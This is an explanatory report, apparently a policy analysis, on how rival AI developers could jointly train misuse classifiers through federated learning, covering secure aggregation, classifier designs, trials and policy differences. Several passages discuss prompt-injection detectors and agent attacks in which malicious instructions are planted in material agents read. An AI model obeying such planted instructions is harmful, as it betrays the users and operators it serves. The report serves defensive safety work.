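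Small groups offer little anonymity, which is a serious disadvantage. One phone's update barely affects a total over thousands of phones, but if three developers train together, each update makes up a large part of the total, and each developer knows who the other two are.

### Hiding each developer's update

In plain federated averaging, the coordinator sees every participant's update, which may reveal something about the conversations it was computed from. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, pointed out that the coordinator needs only the totals of these updates. Their protocol, secure aggregation, gives the coordinator those totals while hiding the individual updates.

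Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the coordinator sums the updates. Suppose developers A, B and C have updates of 5, 3 and 4 to one parameter, using whole numbers for simplicity. A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 2, and B and C share 4.

| Developer | Update | Masks | Number sent |
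|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +7 (with B), +2 (with C) | 14 |
| B | 3 | −7 (with A), +4 (with C) | 0 |
| C | 4 | −2 (with A), −4 (with B) | −2 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The coordinator receives 14, 0 and −2, and learns only that the updates add up to 12, although masks this small would still let it roughly guess the individual updates. In the real protocol, participants draw masks from the whole range of permitted numbers, and sums that exceed the range wrap around, like hours on a clock. Each masked number on its own then looks random.

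The protocol also works for weighted averages. Each participant multiplies its values by its number of examples, then masks both the results and the number of examples. In the earlier example, the coordinator would learn that the weighted values add up to 59,000 and the examples to 100,000. It could then divide the two to get 0.59 without learning how much data each developer has.

A classifier may have millions of parameters, and each needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging millions of masks, each pair of developers agrees on one secret, and both feed it into the same pseudorandom generator to get the same list of masks. The number of pairs is a burden in large groups, as *DisAgg* (2026) explains, but six developers form only 15 pairs. Companies can also verify each other's cryptographic keys directly, whereas phones have to exchange keys through the coordinator, which could secretly substitute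 its own.

The masks stop cancelling if a participant drops out. If C sent nothing, the coordinator would add 14 and 0 and get 14 instead of 8, the sum of A's and B's updates. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by having participants hold pieces of each other's secrets, so that a large enough group can reconstruct the missing masks. But if C's number were only late, the coordinator could remove the reconstructed masks from it when it arrived and read C's update. Each participant therefore adds a second, private mask, and the others help remove either that participant's shared masks or its private mask, but never both.

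A few reliable companies could avoid much of this complexity by abandoning the round and starting again. They would have to train again rather than resend the same updates, because a coordinator that learned a total of 12 for developers A, B and C and then 8 for A and B would know that C's update was 4.

With secure aggregation, participants still see the total, because they need it to update the classifier. A can subtract its own 5 from 12 and learn that B and C contributed 7 between them. If A and B shared their updates with each other, they could work out C's exactly. The protocol therefore protects developers well against an outside coordinator but only weakly against rivals who cooperate, and the protection improves as more developers join. Because the protocol hides every individual update, it also hides sabotaged ones.

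### Which classifier to train

Averaging only works if all participants hold identical copies of the parameters they train, so a joint classifier has to start from a model that every participant is allowed to hold. This rules out some classifiers that developers already have. For example, Anthropic built the second stage of its production system from Claude Haiku 4.5, and rivals could not help train it unless Anthropic gave them that model's parameters.

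In the lightest design, participants share a fixed text encoder and train only a single layer on top of it. The encoder converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the layer converts the embedding into a misuse score. Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, built such a detector for prompts that insert unauthorised instructions into a model's input. The encoder produces 384 numbers per prompt, so the three simulated participants exchanged only 385 parameters in each of ten rounds. The demonstration was small, with 509 prompts, and did not use secure aggregation.

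A single layer takes little compute to train and is easy to inspect, but it can use only the distinctions that the encoder already makes. If the encoder gives a virologist's question and a would-be poisoner's question nearly the same embedding, joint training will not separate them. Yu and colleagues put a small neural network on top of their fixed encoder. This network can combine the numbers in an embedding in more complicated ways, but it still cannot recover details that the encoder discarded.

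Developers could expose user text if they sent each other the embeddings to train centrally, because researchers have reconstructed text almost word for word from sentence embeddings. Yu and colleagues therefore treat sharing embeddings as equivalent to sharing the text.

Participants could instead train all the parameters of a small standalone text model. Such a model can learn new distinctions and guard any developer's chatbot, because it reads only the text. It may not need to be very large. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) adapted a text encoder to four collections of test prompts and outperformed Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, on all four. The comparison favours their detector because they did not adapt Llama Guard to the same collections.

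The third design uses adapters on a larger open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the correction is the product of two thin tables, B and A. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, participants train about 66,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

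But averaging adapters introduces an error, because the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products. Suppose each table is a single number. One participant has B = 1 and A = 4, which gives a correction of 4. Another has B = 3 and A = 2, which gives 6. The average correction is 5, but a coordinator that averages B and A separately gets 2 × 3 = 6. *CFLoRA* (2026) shows that such errors accumulate over successive rounds.

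*A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) describes several remedies. Participants can fix A at the start and train only B. If A is always 2, corrections of 4 and 6 correspond to B values of 2 and 3, and their average of 2.5 gives the correct answer, 5. Another method stacks the participants' adapters side by side and then compresses the result, but the coordinator needs each participant's adapter separately, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Fixing A therefore better suits rivals who want to hide their updates, though it limits what the adapter can learn.

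A small standalone model seems the best choice for a first joint classifier. Adapters mainly save computing power and bandwidth, which large developers have plenty of, while a layer on a fixed encoder may miss the subtle cases for which developers most need each other's data. Each developer could run the joint classifier alongside its existing detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a similar combination, a linear probe with a separate text classifier, gave stronger protection than either alone because the two detect different signs of misuse.

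### Why detectors of internal activity do not average

The linear probe in Anthropic's system reads the guarded model's internal numbers, called activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work on similar detectors. Such probes take little compute to run, but developers cannot average probes they trained on different models.

One reason is that the lists of activations differ in length. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) studied six open-weight models that produce lists of between 2,560 and 4,096 numbers, and a probe needs one parameter for each number. Even when two models' lists have the same length, the hundredth number in one has no particular relation to the hundredth in the other. The same problem ruined the average of the two digit-recognising networks with different starting points.

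*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared probes for four families of models. All of them detected harmful replies well on the kind of data used to train them, but the cosine similarity between any two probes' parameters was below 0.02 in absolute value, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Averaging the probes would weaken each useful direction and add others that are meaningless in the model in question.

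Developers could average probes if they first translated them. Alpman and Altun passed 600 neutral sentences through two models and calculated the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. They applied that rotation to a probe from one model and used the rotated probe on the other. The translated probes kept most of their accuracy when the task was to judge the prompt itself, as in spotting unsafe requests. They did worse on long documents, against attackers who adapted to them, and when the correct label depended on how the model behaved. Averaging translated probes from several models improved the results further.

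This is promising, but the calculation needs both models' activations for the same sentences. Those were easy to get from open-weight models, whereas companies with proprietary models may not want rivals to see them. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception detection, uses a method that doesn't require sharing activations. It describes each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 fixed prompts. This gives 48 numbers that can be compared across models, and each developer could calculate its own privately. Alpman and Altun found that this type of method transferred probes less accurately than rotation did, so developers who want to keep their models' internals secret might have to accept a weaker detector, unless they use a text classifier instead.

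### Who would coordinate

Every deployment that Kuo and colleagues heard about had a single trusted coordinator. It usually combined the updates and also handled contracts and new members. The coordinator was most often the participant that led the group.

In the drug industry, Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. A large AI developer could run a joint misuse classifier in the same way, and it would have the necessary engineers. But its rivals would have to trust it with their updates or insist on secure aggregation. Even then, it could subtract its own update from the total to find its rivals' combined update, which an outside coordinator could not do.

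Banks have tried a more neutral arrangement through Swift, the member-owned cooperative that carries their international payment messages. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes how Swift sends its fraud-detection model to the banks, which train it locally. Swift then combines their updates inside a secure enclave, hardware whose operator cannot read the data it processes. Swift (2025) announced that it and 13 financial institutions had tested joint training on artificial transactions and planned to use real ones next.

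The Frontier Model Forum most resembles Swift in this respect, because it already serves competing developers and has a legal agreement for sharing information. It would need to hire engineers or pay a technology company to run the training, and it would need a wider mandate if the classifier covered ordinary fraud.

Developers could exchange updates directly with one another instead of through a central coordinator. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that such connections are easier between organisations than between phones. But somebody would still have to choose the model, set the training schedule and investigate faults. Avent and colleagues point out that participants would need to trust a central authority with these decisions or make them jointly. Using an outside coordinator with secure aggregation would probably be simpler.

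### What participants must agree on first

Participants first need to agree on whether to label single prompts, exchanges or whole conversations, and on what counts as prohibited use. If one developer labels questions about making a pathogen more transmissible as misuse and another labels them as legitimate research, their updates will partly cancel. Participants can build on an existing scheme, such as the hazard categories from the industry group MLCommons that Llama Guard 3 follows (*FedDetox*, 2026). They would also need worked examples and a way to resolve disagreements, because a list of categories does not settle borderline cases.

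The data must be in the same format too. In the MELLODDY project, ten drug companies converted their chemical structures to a common standard before training a model together, according to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*. AI developers would need similar rules for handling long conversations, translations and attached files, and for removing personal details.

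The test set should contain examples that nobody uses for training, and participants should agree on the passing score before they see any results. Kuo and colleagues report that organisations often want joint training to match training on pooled data, even when the law prevents them from pooling data to make the comparison. A more practical test is whether the joint classifier catches more misuse than a participant's own classifier at the same false positive rate. Each participant could run this test on its own recent traffic and report only the counts.

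Each developer would still need its own threshold. Alpman and Altun found that a threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt can produce too many false alarms on another. A developer with many biologists among its customers might need a higher threshold than one that mostly serves programmers.

Release rules would determine who gets the classifier and what they may do with it. In the projects that Kuo and colleagues studied, participants typically contributed roughly equally and all received the final model. This worked best for organisations of similar size, since those with the least data tend to gain the most. Because abusers move between services, that is a reason to include small developers when training a misuse classifier. Large developers might therefore have good reason to accept an arrangement that benefits smaller ones more, perhaps charging them a fee or asking them to contribute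 test cases.

Participants would also have to agree on how quickly to release updates. Weekly retraining worked well in the experiment by Piet and colleagues, but weekly releases would be difficult if six companies' lawyers and security teams had to approve each one. The agreement could instead allow any version that passed the tests to be released automatically, and let each developer return to the previous version if false alarms rose.

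Finally, the agreement should specify what happens when a participant leaves. After many rounds of averaging, the coordinator cannot simply subtract one developer's influence, because every later update built on it. Some of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees stressed the need to update the model when a participant opts out. Kuo and colleagues suggest one option, which is to merge separately trained models just once so that the coordinator could later subtract a departing participant's contribution. But McMahan and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a single average of separately trained models is no better than one participant's model. Most groups would do better to let the remaining participants keep the current classifier and to exclude the departing developer's data from the next full retraining.

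## What have trials of joint training shown?

Agreeing on labels, tests and release rules would take a lot of work, so developers would first want evidence that joint training produces a better classifier. Trials can compare the joint classifier with one trained on pooled data and with the ones each participant could train alone. Whether the participants were real competitors also matters, because a researcher who splits one dataset into parts does not face the problems of trust and negotiation.

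The trials of misuse detection have mostly been simulations on public data. The trials with real rivals come from drug discovery and banking.

### Attacks on chatbots and AI agents

Jayathilaka set aside 102 of the 509 prompts, half of them malicious, to test the detector of prompt injections, or unauthorised instructions. The three simulated participants received 203, 101 and 103 of the remaining prompts. About 90% of the first participant's prompts were harmless, and about 90% of the third's were malicious. The study gives conflicting figures for the second. The federated classifier and one trained on all 407 prompts pooled together both labelled every test prompt correctly.

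Both methods scored perfectly, so the test was too easy to reveal any difference between them. The study also didn't test the participants' own classifiers, so it cannot show whether any participant gained by joining. And 51 harmless test prompts are too few to measure a false positive rate as low as Anthropic's 0.1%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in fourteen chance of flagging none of the 51.

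Yu and colleagues put their guard for teams of AI agents through a harder test. The guard reads the messages that agents send one another and scores how likely each agent is to do something unsafe. The researchers measured its performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For example, if two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe cases score 0.6 and 0.1, the unsafe case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

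In the first experiment, four simulated operators trained on cases from the same collection, dealt out at random. In the largest collection, Agent-SafetyBench, each operator had 400 training cases. The researchers repeated the experiment with two smaller collections:

| Collection | Operator alone | Pooled data | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.726 |
| R-Judge | 0.762 | 0.810 | 0.895 |
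| AgentDojo | 0.584 | 0.676 | 0.680 |

Joint training scored 0.06 to 0.13 higher than training alone. It also scored higher than training on pooled data, which is surprising because both methods used the same data. This is possibly because the pooled detector was an earlier design, G-Safeguard, which represents each agent's messages differently. Plain federated averaging scored only 0.653 on AgentDojo, below the pooled detector. Chance may also have contributed, since the R-Judge and AgentDojo test sets had just 113 and 47 cases.

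The second experiment involved eight operators, two for each of four kinds of case. Here the researchers compared joint training with pooling the same cases:

| Kind of case | Pooled data | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through tools | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.662 | 0.673 |
| R-Judge | 0.798 | 0.797 |
| AgentDojo | 0.619 | 0.589 |

Joint training came within 0.03 of pooled training on every kind of case. Detectors trained only on a single different kind of case averaged between 0.537 and 0.573, little better than guessing. A developer would be in a similar position if it faced an attack that only its rivals had seen. But the comparison left out operators that trained alone on their own kind of case, so it doesn't show how much each would gain from joint training on familiar attacks. On AgentDojo, pooled training itself did not perform very well, so coming close to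 it is a modest achievement.

Joint training did much worse when the operators' data were very unequal. In the most extreme split, where half the operators had no unsafe cases, the joint guard scored 0.578, compared with 0.509 for operators training alone and about 0.7 for pooled training. Joint training therefore matched pooling in the earlier result partly because of how the researchers divided the cases.

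They also ran the guard live against attacks that planted malicious instructions in material the agents read. The attacks succeeded 40.1% of the time with no guard, 31.7% with guards operators trained alone, 26.2% with the pooled guard and 23.0% with the joint one. These figures come from one training run per guard, but they show a practical benefit that AUROC alone cannot.

The false positive rate is a bigger obstacle to using such a guard on chatbot traffic. The threshold in these tests allowed the guard to flag up to 10% of harmless cases, which would mean up to a million false flags a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations. When unsafe cases were reduced to 5% of the total and distributed unevenly, the joint guard caught just 22% of them at that false positive rate, while flagging cases at random would have caught 10%.

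### Phishing and abusive posts

Phishing detection raises a similar privacy problem, because the most useful training data are the web addresses that people actually visit. *Federate Phishing Detection*, by Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by Mozilla, reports a simulation in which ten participants with about 83,000 addresses each trained a joint classifier. Joint training reached 95.2% accuracy and pooled training 98.4%, so the joint classifier made three times as many errors. The joint classifier trained for only three rounds, with one pass over the local data in each, while the pooled one made 20 passes, so longer joint training might have closed some of the gap. But each participant had a random sample of the same data, which made the task easier than it would be for real companies.

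Dogan, Buyuktanir and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an Effective Federated Learning-Based Defense System Against Phishing Attacks*, designed a detector that reads a web page's source code on the user's phone. It caught 80.6% of phishing pages, and 90.4% of the pages it flagged were phishing. Together with its overall accuracy of 86.0%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of legitimate pages. The researchers had aimed to keep that rate below 20%, a limit far too high for a misuse classifier.

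Results for text messages are more encouraging. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of the field, cites a federated spam detector for Vietnamese messages that performed at least as well as one trained on pooled data.

These phishing studies used artificial participants, whereas *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) treated Mastodon servers as the participants. Mastodon is a social network of independently run servers whose administrators set their own rules. The researchers collected 219,577 public posts from 50 servers. Each server trained a model on 128 labelled posts and averaged it with the models of the two servers whose users discussed the most similar topics.

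They measured performance by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms and gives the two classes equal weight, however rare one of them is:

| Task | Server alone | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harmful posts | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Finding posts by bots | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Deciding which posts need a content warning | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Joint training helped most when labelled examples were scarce. Increasing the number of partners from two to ten raised the score for harmful posts by 4% when each server had 128 labelled posts, but by 20% when each had 16. A developer with a handful of confirmed cases of some kind of misuse is about as short of labelled examples as the servers with 16.

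In the study, joint training did better than training alone on data that differed from server to server, but the researchers did not compare it with pooled training. The servers are not commercial rivals, and their administrators took no part. The researchers labeled harmful posts using Google's Perspective tool, which scores how harmful a text seems, rather than the administrators' own decisions. When they reversed the labels on half the servers, joint training did worse than training alone.

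Large AI developers could instead have a powerful language model judge each conversation, which a small social network may not be able to afford. *DeTox-Fed* (Leonidou, Salamanos and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with joint training for detecting toxic conversations on Mastodon and a similar network, Pleroma. Its joint detector, which relies mainly on who replies to whom and on the emotional tone of the posts, had a macro-F1 of 0.68 to 0.70 on Pleroma and up to 0.75 on Mastodon. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, shown 20 labelled examples from a server, reached about 0.74 on Pleroma and 0.80 on Mastodon without further training. The two methods were tested on different samples of conversations, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

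Even so, the result weakens the case for joint training. If a capable model can recognise a new attack from a short description and a few examples, developers could exchange those instead of training together. But running a large model on every conversation costs more. The joint detector cost about $0.32 to train and run on the Mastodon data, while the tests of commercial language models cost between $5 and $53. Developers could reduce this cost by using the large model only on conversations that a cheap first-stage detector has flagged, as Anthropic does.

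### Ten rival drug companies

The best evidence that direct competitors can train a model together comes from MELLODDY, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022. Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, wanted to predict how candidate molecules would behave in laboratory tests, but would not show one another their past test results, which they regarded as trade secrets. *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's main scientific paper, reports more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules across the companies.

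*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with two parts. The "trunk" turned a molecule's structure into a list of numbers useful for many different predictions. All ten companies trained it together, using secure aggregation to hide their individual updates. Each company kept private control of its own "head", which turned those numbers into predictions for that company's tests. AI developers could copy this design by sharing the part of a classifier that learns from wording and keeping private the part that decides what to prohibit.

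All ten companies ended up with better models than they had trained alone. The typical gain was 4% for classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% for estimating how active they were. These percentages are smaller than they may sound, because they measure how much of the distance to a perfect score the joint model covered:

gain = (joint score − own score) / (1 − own score)

The companies' own models had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on classification, according to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. For a company that started at 0.7, a 4% gain would close 0.012 of the 0.3 gap to a perfect score, raising its score to 0.712.

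The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew by 10%, which may be more relevant to misuse detection. Other companies' data apparently helped more with unfamiliar molecules than with familiar ones, and another developer's data would likewise probably help most with unfamiliar attacks. The gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug, perhaps because companies run those tests in more similar ways.

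MELLODDY cannot show how close joint training came to pooled training, because the companies never pooled their data. Its size also makes it expensive to copy. VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* gives an estimated budget of €18.4 million, with funding from a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. Cloud computing in the final year cost $1.189 million, so most of the budget probably went to other things.

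The companies' need for secrecy created much of the work. An outside firm audited the platform, and each company's security experts then reviewed the findings and the code. After that, at least three companies had to approve every change to the code. Only a company's own staff could access its part of the system, so engineers elsewhere had to help fix faults they could not see. One company's mistake could also force all the others to repeat their work.

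Training one model typically took about 20 passes over the data, each taking between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, or roughly one and a half to eleven days in total. That would be awkward for a misuse classifier that needed weekly updates. But developers would have far less data to process, since confirmed misuse is rare, and could choose a much smaller model.

### What the drug companies did next

The project's official report, CORDIS's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY*, states that MELLODDY met its aims and that the partners planned to offer the technology to other drug companies for a fee. But the benefits were uneven. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," said Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist quoted in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. The main scientific paper likewise found that adding data kept improving the models,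 but by less each time.

AI developers could face the same difficulty. In MELLODDY, even the largest contributors gained something, and public money covered part of the cost. Without outside funding, the largest contributor to a joint misuse classifier might gain less from taking part.

Drug companies have continued to train models together since MELLODDY ended, which suggests they find it worthwhile. More than 600 companies applied to join Eli Lilly's TuneLab platform. By April 2026, Lilly had accepted about 50, after interviews to assess the quality of their science. Five companies are also piloting joint training of models for antibodies and similar drugs.

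Another group of five companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, trained a model called OpenFold3 to predict how molecules attach to proteins. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* independently reported their participation. Apheris, the software company that ran the training, claims in *A new operational standard for industrial federation* that the training took less than ten weeks. Later projects can apparently move much faster than MELLODDY, which had to build its platform first.

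The reported improvement was also much larger. According to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, the share of molecules the model positioned correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8% on 1,056 protein structures it had not trained on. These are a vendor's figures for its own product. They compare the joint model with the public version it started from, so it is unclear how much of the gain a company could have achieved with its own data alone. The companies' commitment may be better evidence. According to Apheris' *Federated Network*, four large drug companies had become founding partners of a further network by September 2026, which adds measurements of how strongly molecules bind.

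Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who took part in MELLODDY, has suggested that drug companies might do better to produce and publish new data together than to do more federated learning, because existing data cover too narrow a range of molecules. AI developers could not safely publish working jailbreaks for biological weapons, but they could jointly pay testers to invent new attacks and exchange the results privately. This would avoid most of the privacy problem because it would not involve users' conversations.

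### Fraud detection at banks

Bank fraud is closer to AI misuse than drug discovery is, because fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection. Swift announced in 2025 that, in its trial with 13 financial institutions, the joint model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. This advantage over working alone is far larger than the one MELLODDY found, as one would expect if a fraud leaves traces at several banks and each bank sees only some of them.

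However, the transactions were artificial, so their designers had to decide what fraud looks like and how it spreads across institutions, and those decisions affect how much a joint model can gain. Artificial fraudsters also cannot respond to a detector. Catching twice as many frauds is much less useful if the model also flags twice as many honest payments.

The trial showed that competing institutions could run the technology together. But it involved no customer data, so it could not show whether their lawyers and regulators would accept the arrangement for real payments. The planned trial on real transactions would test both accuracy and the legal arrangements under conditions much closer to those AI developers would face.

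### How far the results apply to misuse classifiers

MELLODDY's organisational lessons probably apply to AI developers better than its accuracy figures do. Ten rival drug companies agreed on data formats, passed a security audit and completed three annual rounds of training without revealing their records to one another. Six AI developers with large engineering teams should be able to do the same. But drug companies' old measurements stay useful, because a molecule behaves the same way whatever a model predicts, whereas jailbreaks become outdated. A joint classifier would therefore need frequent updates to keep its advantage.

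None of these trials used an AI developer's real traffic, and those on misuse and abuse mostly tested detectors on fixed sets of examples. In real use, attackers would try to evade a joint classifier, and a method that worked against one participant might work against the others, since all would be running much the same classifier. This is another reason for developers to keep their own detectors as well. Participants might also supply false data. MELLODDY's risk analysis largely dismissed this threat because each company needed an accurate model itself.

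The simulations also made it easier for participants to agree than it would be in practice. For example, a single automated judge labelled all the Agent-SafetyBench cases, so every simulated operator had the same definition of unsafe behaviour.

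## Do developers' data and rules differ too much for one classifier?

Unlike the participants in most simulations, real developers have different customers and write their own rules, so a pattern that helps one may be useless or even wrong for another. Technical papers call such differences heterogeneity. Four kinds matter for a joint misuse classifier:

| Difference | Example | Can developers repair it? |
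|---|---|---|
| Users and languages | One developer sees romance scams in Portuguese, another sees malware requests in English | Mostly, and filling such gaps is a main reason to train together |
| Rates of misuse | One conversation in 1,000 is misuse at developer A, one in 100,000 at developer B | Yes, with local thresholds |
| Rules | One developer allows election leaflets and another bans them | Only if the classifier can take each developer's rules into account |
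| Attacks on one model | A jailbreak works on only one company's chatbot | Partly, though other developers may gain little from learning about it |

A developer that has never seen a Portuguese romance scam can learn from one that has, if the shared text model handles Portuguese. The main danger is that the largest developer's traffic dominates. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues gave each kind of case equal weight, which raised their guard's AUROC by 0.084 on R-Judge and 0.070 on AgentDojo. Developers could balance languages the same way.

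### Correcting for different rates of misuse

A classifier's score depends partly on how common misuse was in its training data. Suppose misuse makes up a share r of the joint training data and a share r′ of one developer's traffic. If misuse looks the same in both, and harmless conversations do too, the developer can correct a score p as follows:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + log(r′/(1 − r′)) − log(r/(1 − r))

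Here p′ is the corrected probability, and log(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of misuse. The correction shifts every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale. If 10% of the training examples are misuse, a score of 0.9 means very different things to developers A and B:

| | Training data | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of misuse | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Shift in log-odds | 0 | −4.7 | −9.3 |
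| Chance of misuse at a score of 0.9 | 90% | 7.5% | 0.08% |
| Score at which misuse is as likely as not | 0.5 | 0.991 | 0.99991 |

The shift does not change the order of the scores, so moving the threshold has the same effect. A developer that sets its threshold by the false positive rate on its own harmless traffic does not need to know r′, which is hard to estimate when misuse is rare.

Unequal rates of unsafe cases can also disrupt training, and adjusting the threshold cannot repair that. When half the operators in the experiment by Yu and colleagues had no unsafe cases, plain federated averaging produced an AUROC of 0.522, barely better than guessing. Giving rare unsafe cases more weight made things worse. With 5% unsafe cases, unevenly distributed, the share of unsafe cases caught at a 10% false positive rate fell from 22% to 0.9%, because a handful of cases counted 19 times as much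 as the others. Correcting for different rates after training seems safer.

### When the same prompt gets opposite labels

Suppose developers A and B have equal weight, label the same prompts, and disagree on 10% of them. A classifier that doesn't take the developer's identity as an input gives each prompt the same label for both, so it is wrong for one of them on every disputed prompt. Even if it makes no other mistakes, its error rates for A and B add up to 10%, an average of 5%. It could be wrong 5% of the time for each, or never for A and 10% of the time for B. More data or a better averaging method cannot lower the total.

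With more participants, the average error can look small even when all the errors affect one developer. If five of six developers agree and the sixth labels 10% of prompts differently, a classifier that follows the majority is wrong on 10% of prompts for the sixth developer, but its average error across all six is only 1.7%.

Separate thresholds can help if one developer is simply stricter than the other. When half the labels for a prompt are "misuse" and half are "harmless", standard training pushes the classifier's score toward 0.5. If A is the stricter developer, it could flag everything above 0.3 while B flags everything above 0.7, and each would get the result it wants on the disputed prompts. However, the classifier also gives middling scores to prompts it can't classify confidently, so A would flag many of those too.

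This solution fails when each developer is stricter on a different subject, as OpenAI and Anthropic are. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits deceptive political content and hidden sponsorship but not campaigning itself. An openly attributed leaflet for a council candidate would therefore appear to break only OpenAI's rules. Anthropic is stricter on sexual content. It bans erotic chats, while OpenAI bans sexual violence, non-consensual content and the sexualisation of children, but not erotica for adults in general. If leaflets and erotica both scored 0.5, no threshold would let OpenAI flag the leaflets and allow the erotica.

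The classifier could instead produce a separate score for each subject, so that OpenAI could ignore the score for erotica and Anthropic could ignore the one for campaigning. Commercial tools already allow such choices. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system that lets customers set the prohibited categories and the threshold for each request without retraining. Disagreements within a category are harder to resolve.

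### A closer comparison: cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a good test because an attacker and a professional tester may ask for the same code. Anthropic forbids many activities, including creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, but exempts authorised security research and testing. OpenAI's general policy has one short clause against compromising or breaching other people's systems. In its mid-2026 guidance for security professionals, OpenAI counts dual-use work as cyber abuse if it is done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation.

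The two companies therefore agree on the main principle but may still label some requests differently. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals fewer restrictions, in three tiers. Even in the highest tier, it bans denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. Suppose a tester asks for a tool to flood their own company's website to see whether it copes. An authorised test like this would not seem to be abuse under OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic might well label the request as prohibited.

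The larger problem is that the correct label often depends on who is asking. Anthropic allows exploit development only in its two higher tiers, which are open to organisations but not individuals. It therefore permits a request for exploit code from an approved testing firm but prohibits the same request from an independent researcher. A classifier trained only on the text would receive opposite labels for identical prompts, even if Anthropic were the only participant.

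Participants could avoid much of this conflict by labelling what a prompt asks for, such as "exploit development", instead of whether they allow it. Each developer would then check whether the account has permission for it. This would require more detailed categories, and some cases would still be borderline. But developers can agree on what a request asks for more easily than on who should be allowed to make it.

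Labels that record permission also become outdated when the rules change. Anthropic (2025) added a section on compromising computers and networks in a revision that took effect in September 2025. OpenAI has listed five policy revisions since the start of 2023. If six developers revised their rules at that pace, there would be a revision about every two months. Access programmes can change even faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported new "Blue" and "Red" access tiers in August 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced another specialised model in November.

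### Why local training pulls the copies apart

Even if developers agree on every label, differences in their data can distort federated averaging. Suppose a classifier has one parameter, w. Developer A's average penalty is w², which is lowest at 0, and developer B's is 9(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The average of the two penalties is lowest at 0.9, because B's rises more steeply. But if each developer trains until its own penalty stops falling, A returns 0, B returns 1, and the coordinator's average is 0.5 in every round.

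Researchers call this "client drift". One remedy, FedProx, adds a penalty for moving away from the shared classifier, so each participant minimises

local penalty + (μ/2) · (w − w(t))²

where w(t) is the value at the start of the round and μ sets how strongly the shared value holds the copies back. With μ = 18, the rounds in the example settle at about 0.83 instead of 0.5. A larger μ would bring the result closer to 0.9, but training would take more rounds because each one would move the classifier less.

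Another method, SCAFFOLD, estimates how each participant's pull on the parameters differs from the group's and subtracts the difference from every local training step. At 0.9, A's data pull the parameter down as strongly as B's pull it up. SCAFFOLD subtracts both pulls, so neither copy moves and the classifier can stay at the best value.

FedProx has improved on federated averaging more consistently than SCAFFOLD in recent tests. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) compared nine methods for training a language model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 19% lower with FedProx than with federated averaging at the lowest level of heterogeneity and 34% lower at the highest. SCAFFOLD was slightly worse than federated averaging at the lowest level and 18% better at the highest.

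Other experiments found smaller gains. *Personalized Federated Learning for Gradient Alignment* (2026) gave each participant different language tasks, and federated averaging, FedProx and SCAFFOLD had average scores within two points of one another. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues where half the operators had no unsafe cases, FedProx's penalty raised the AUROC from 0.522 to 0.578, still far below that of pooled training.

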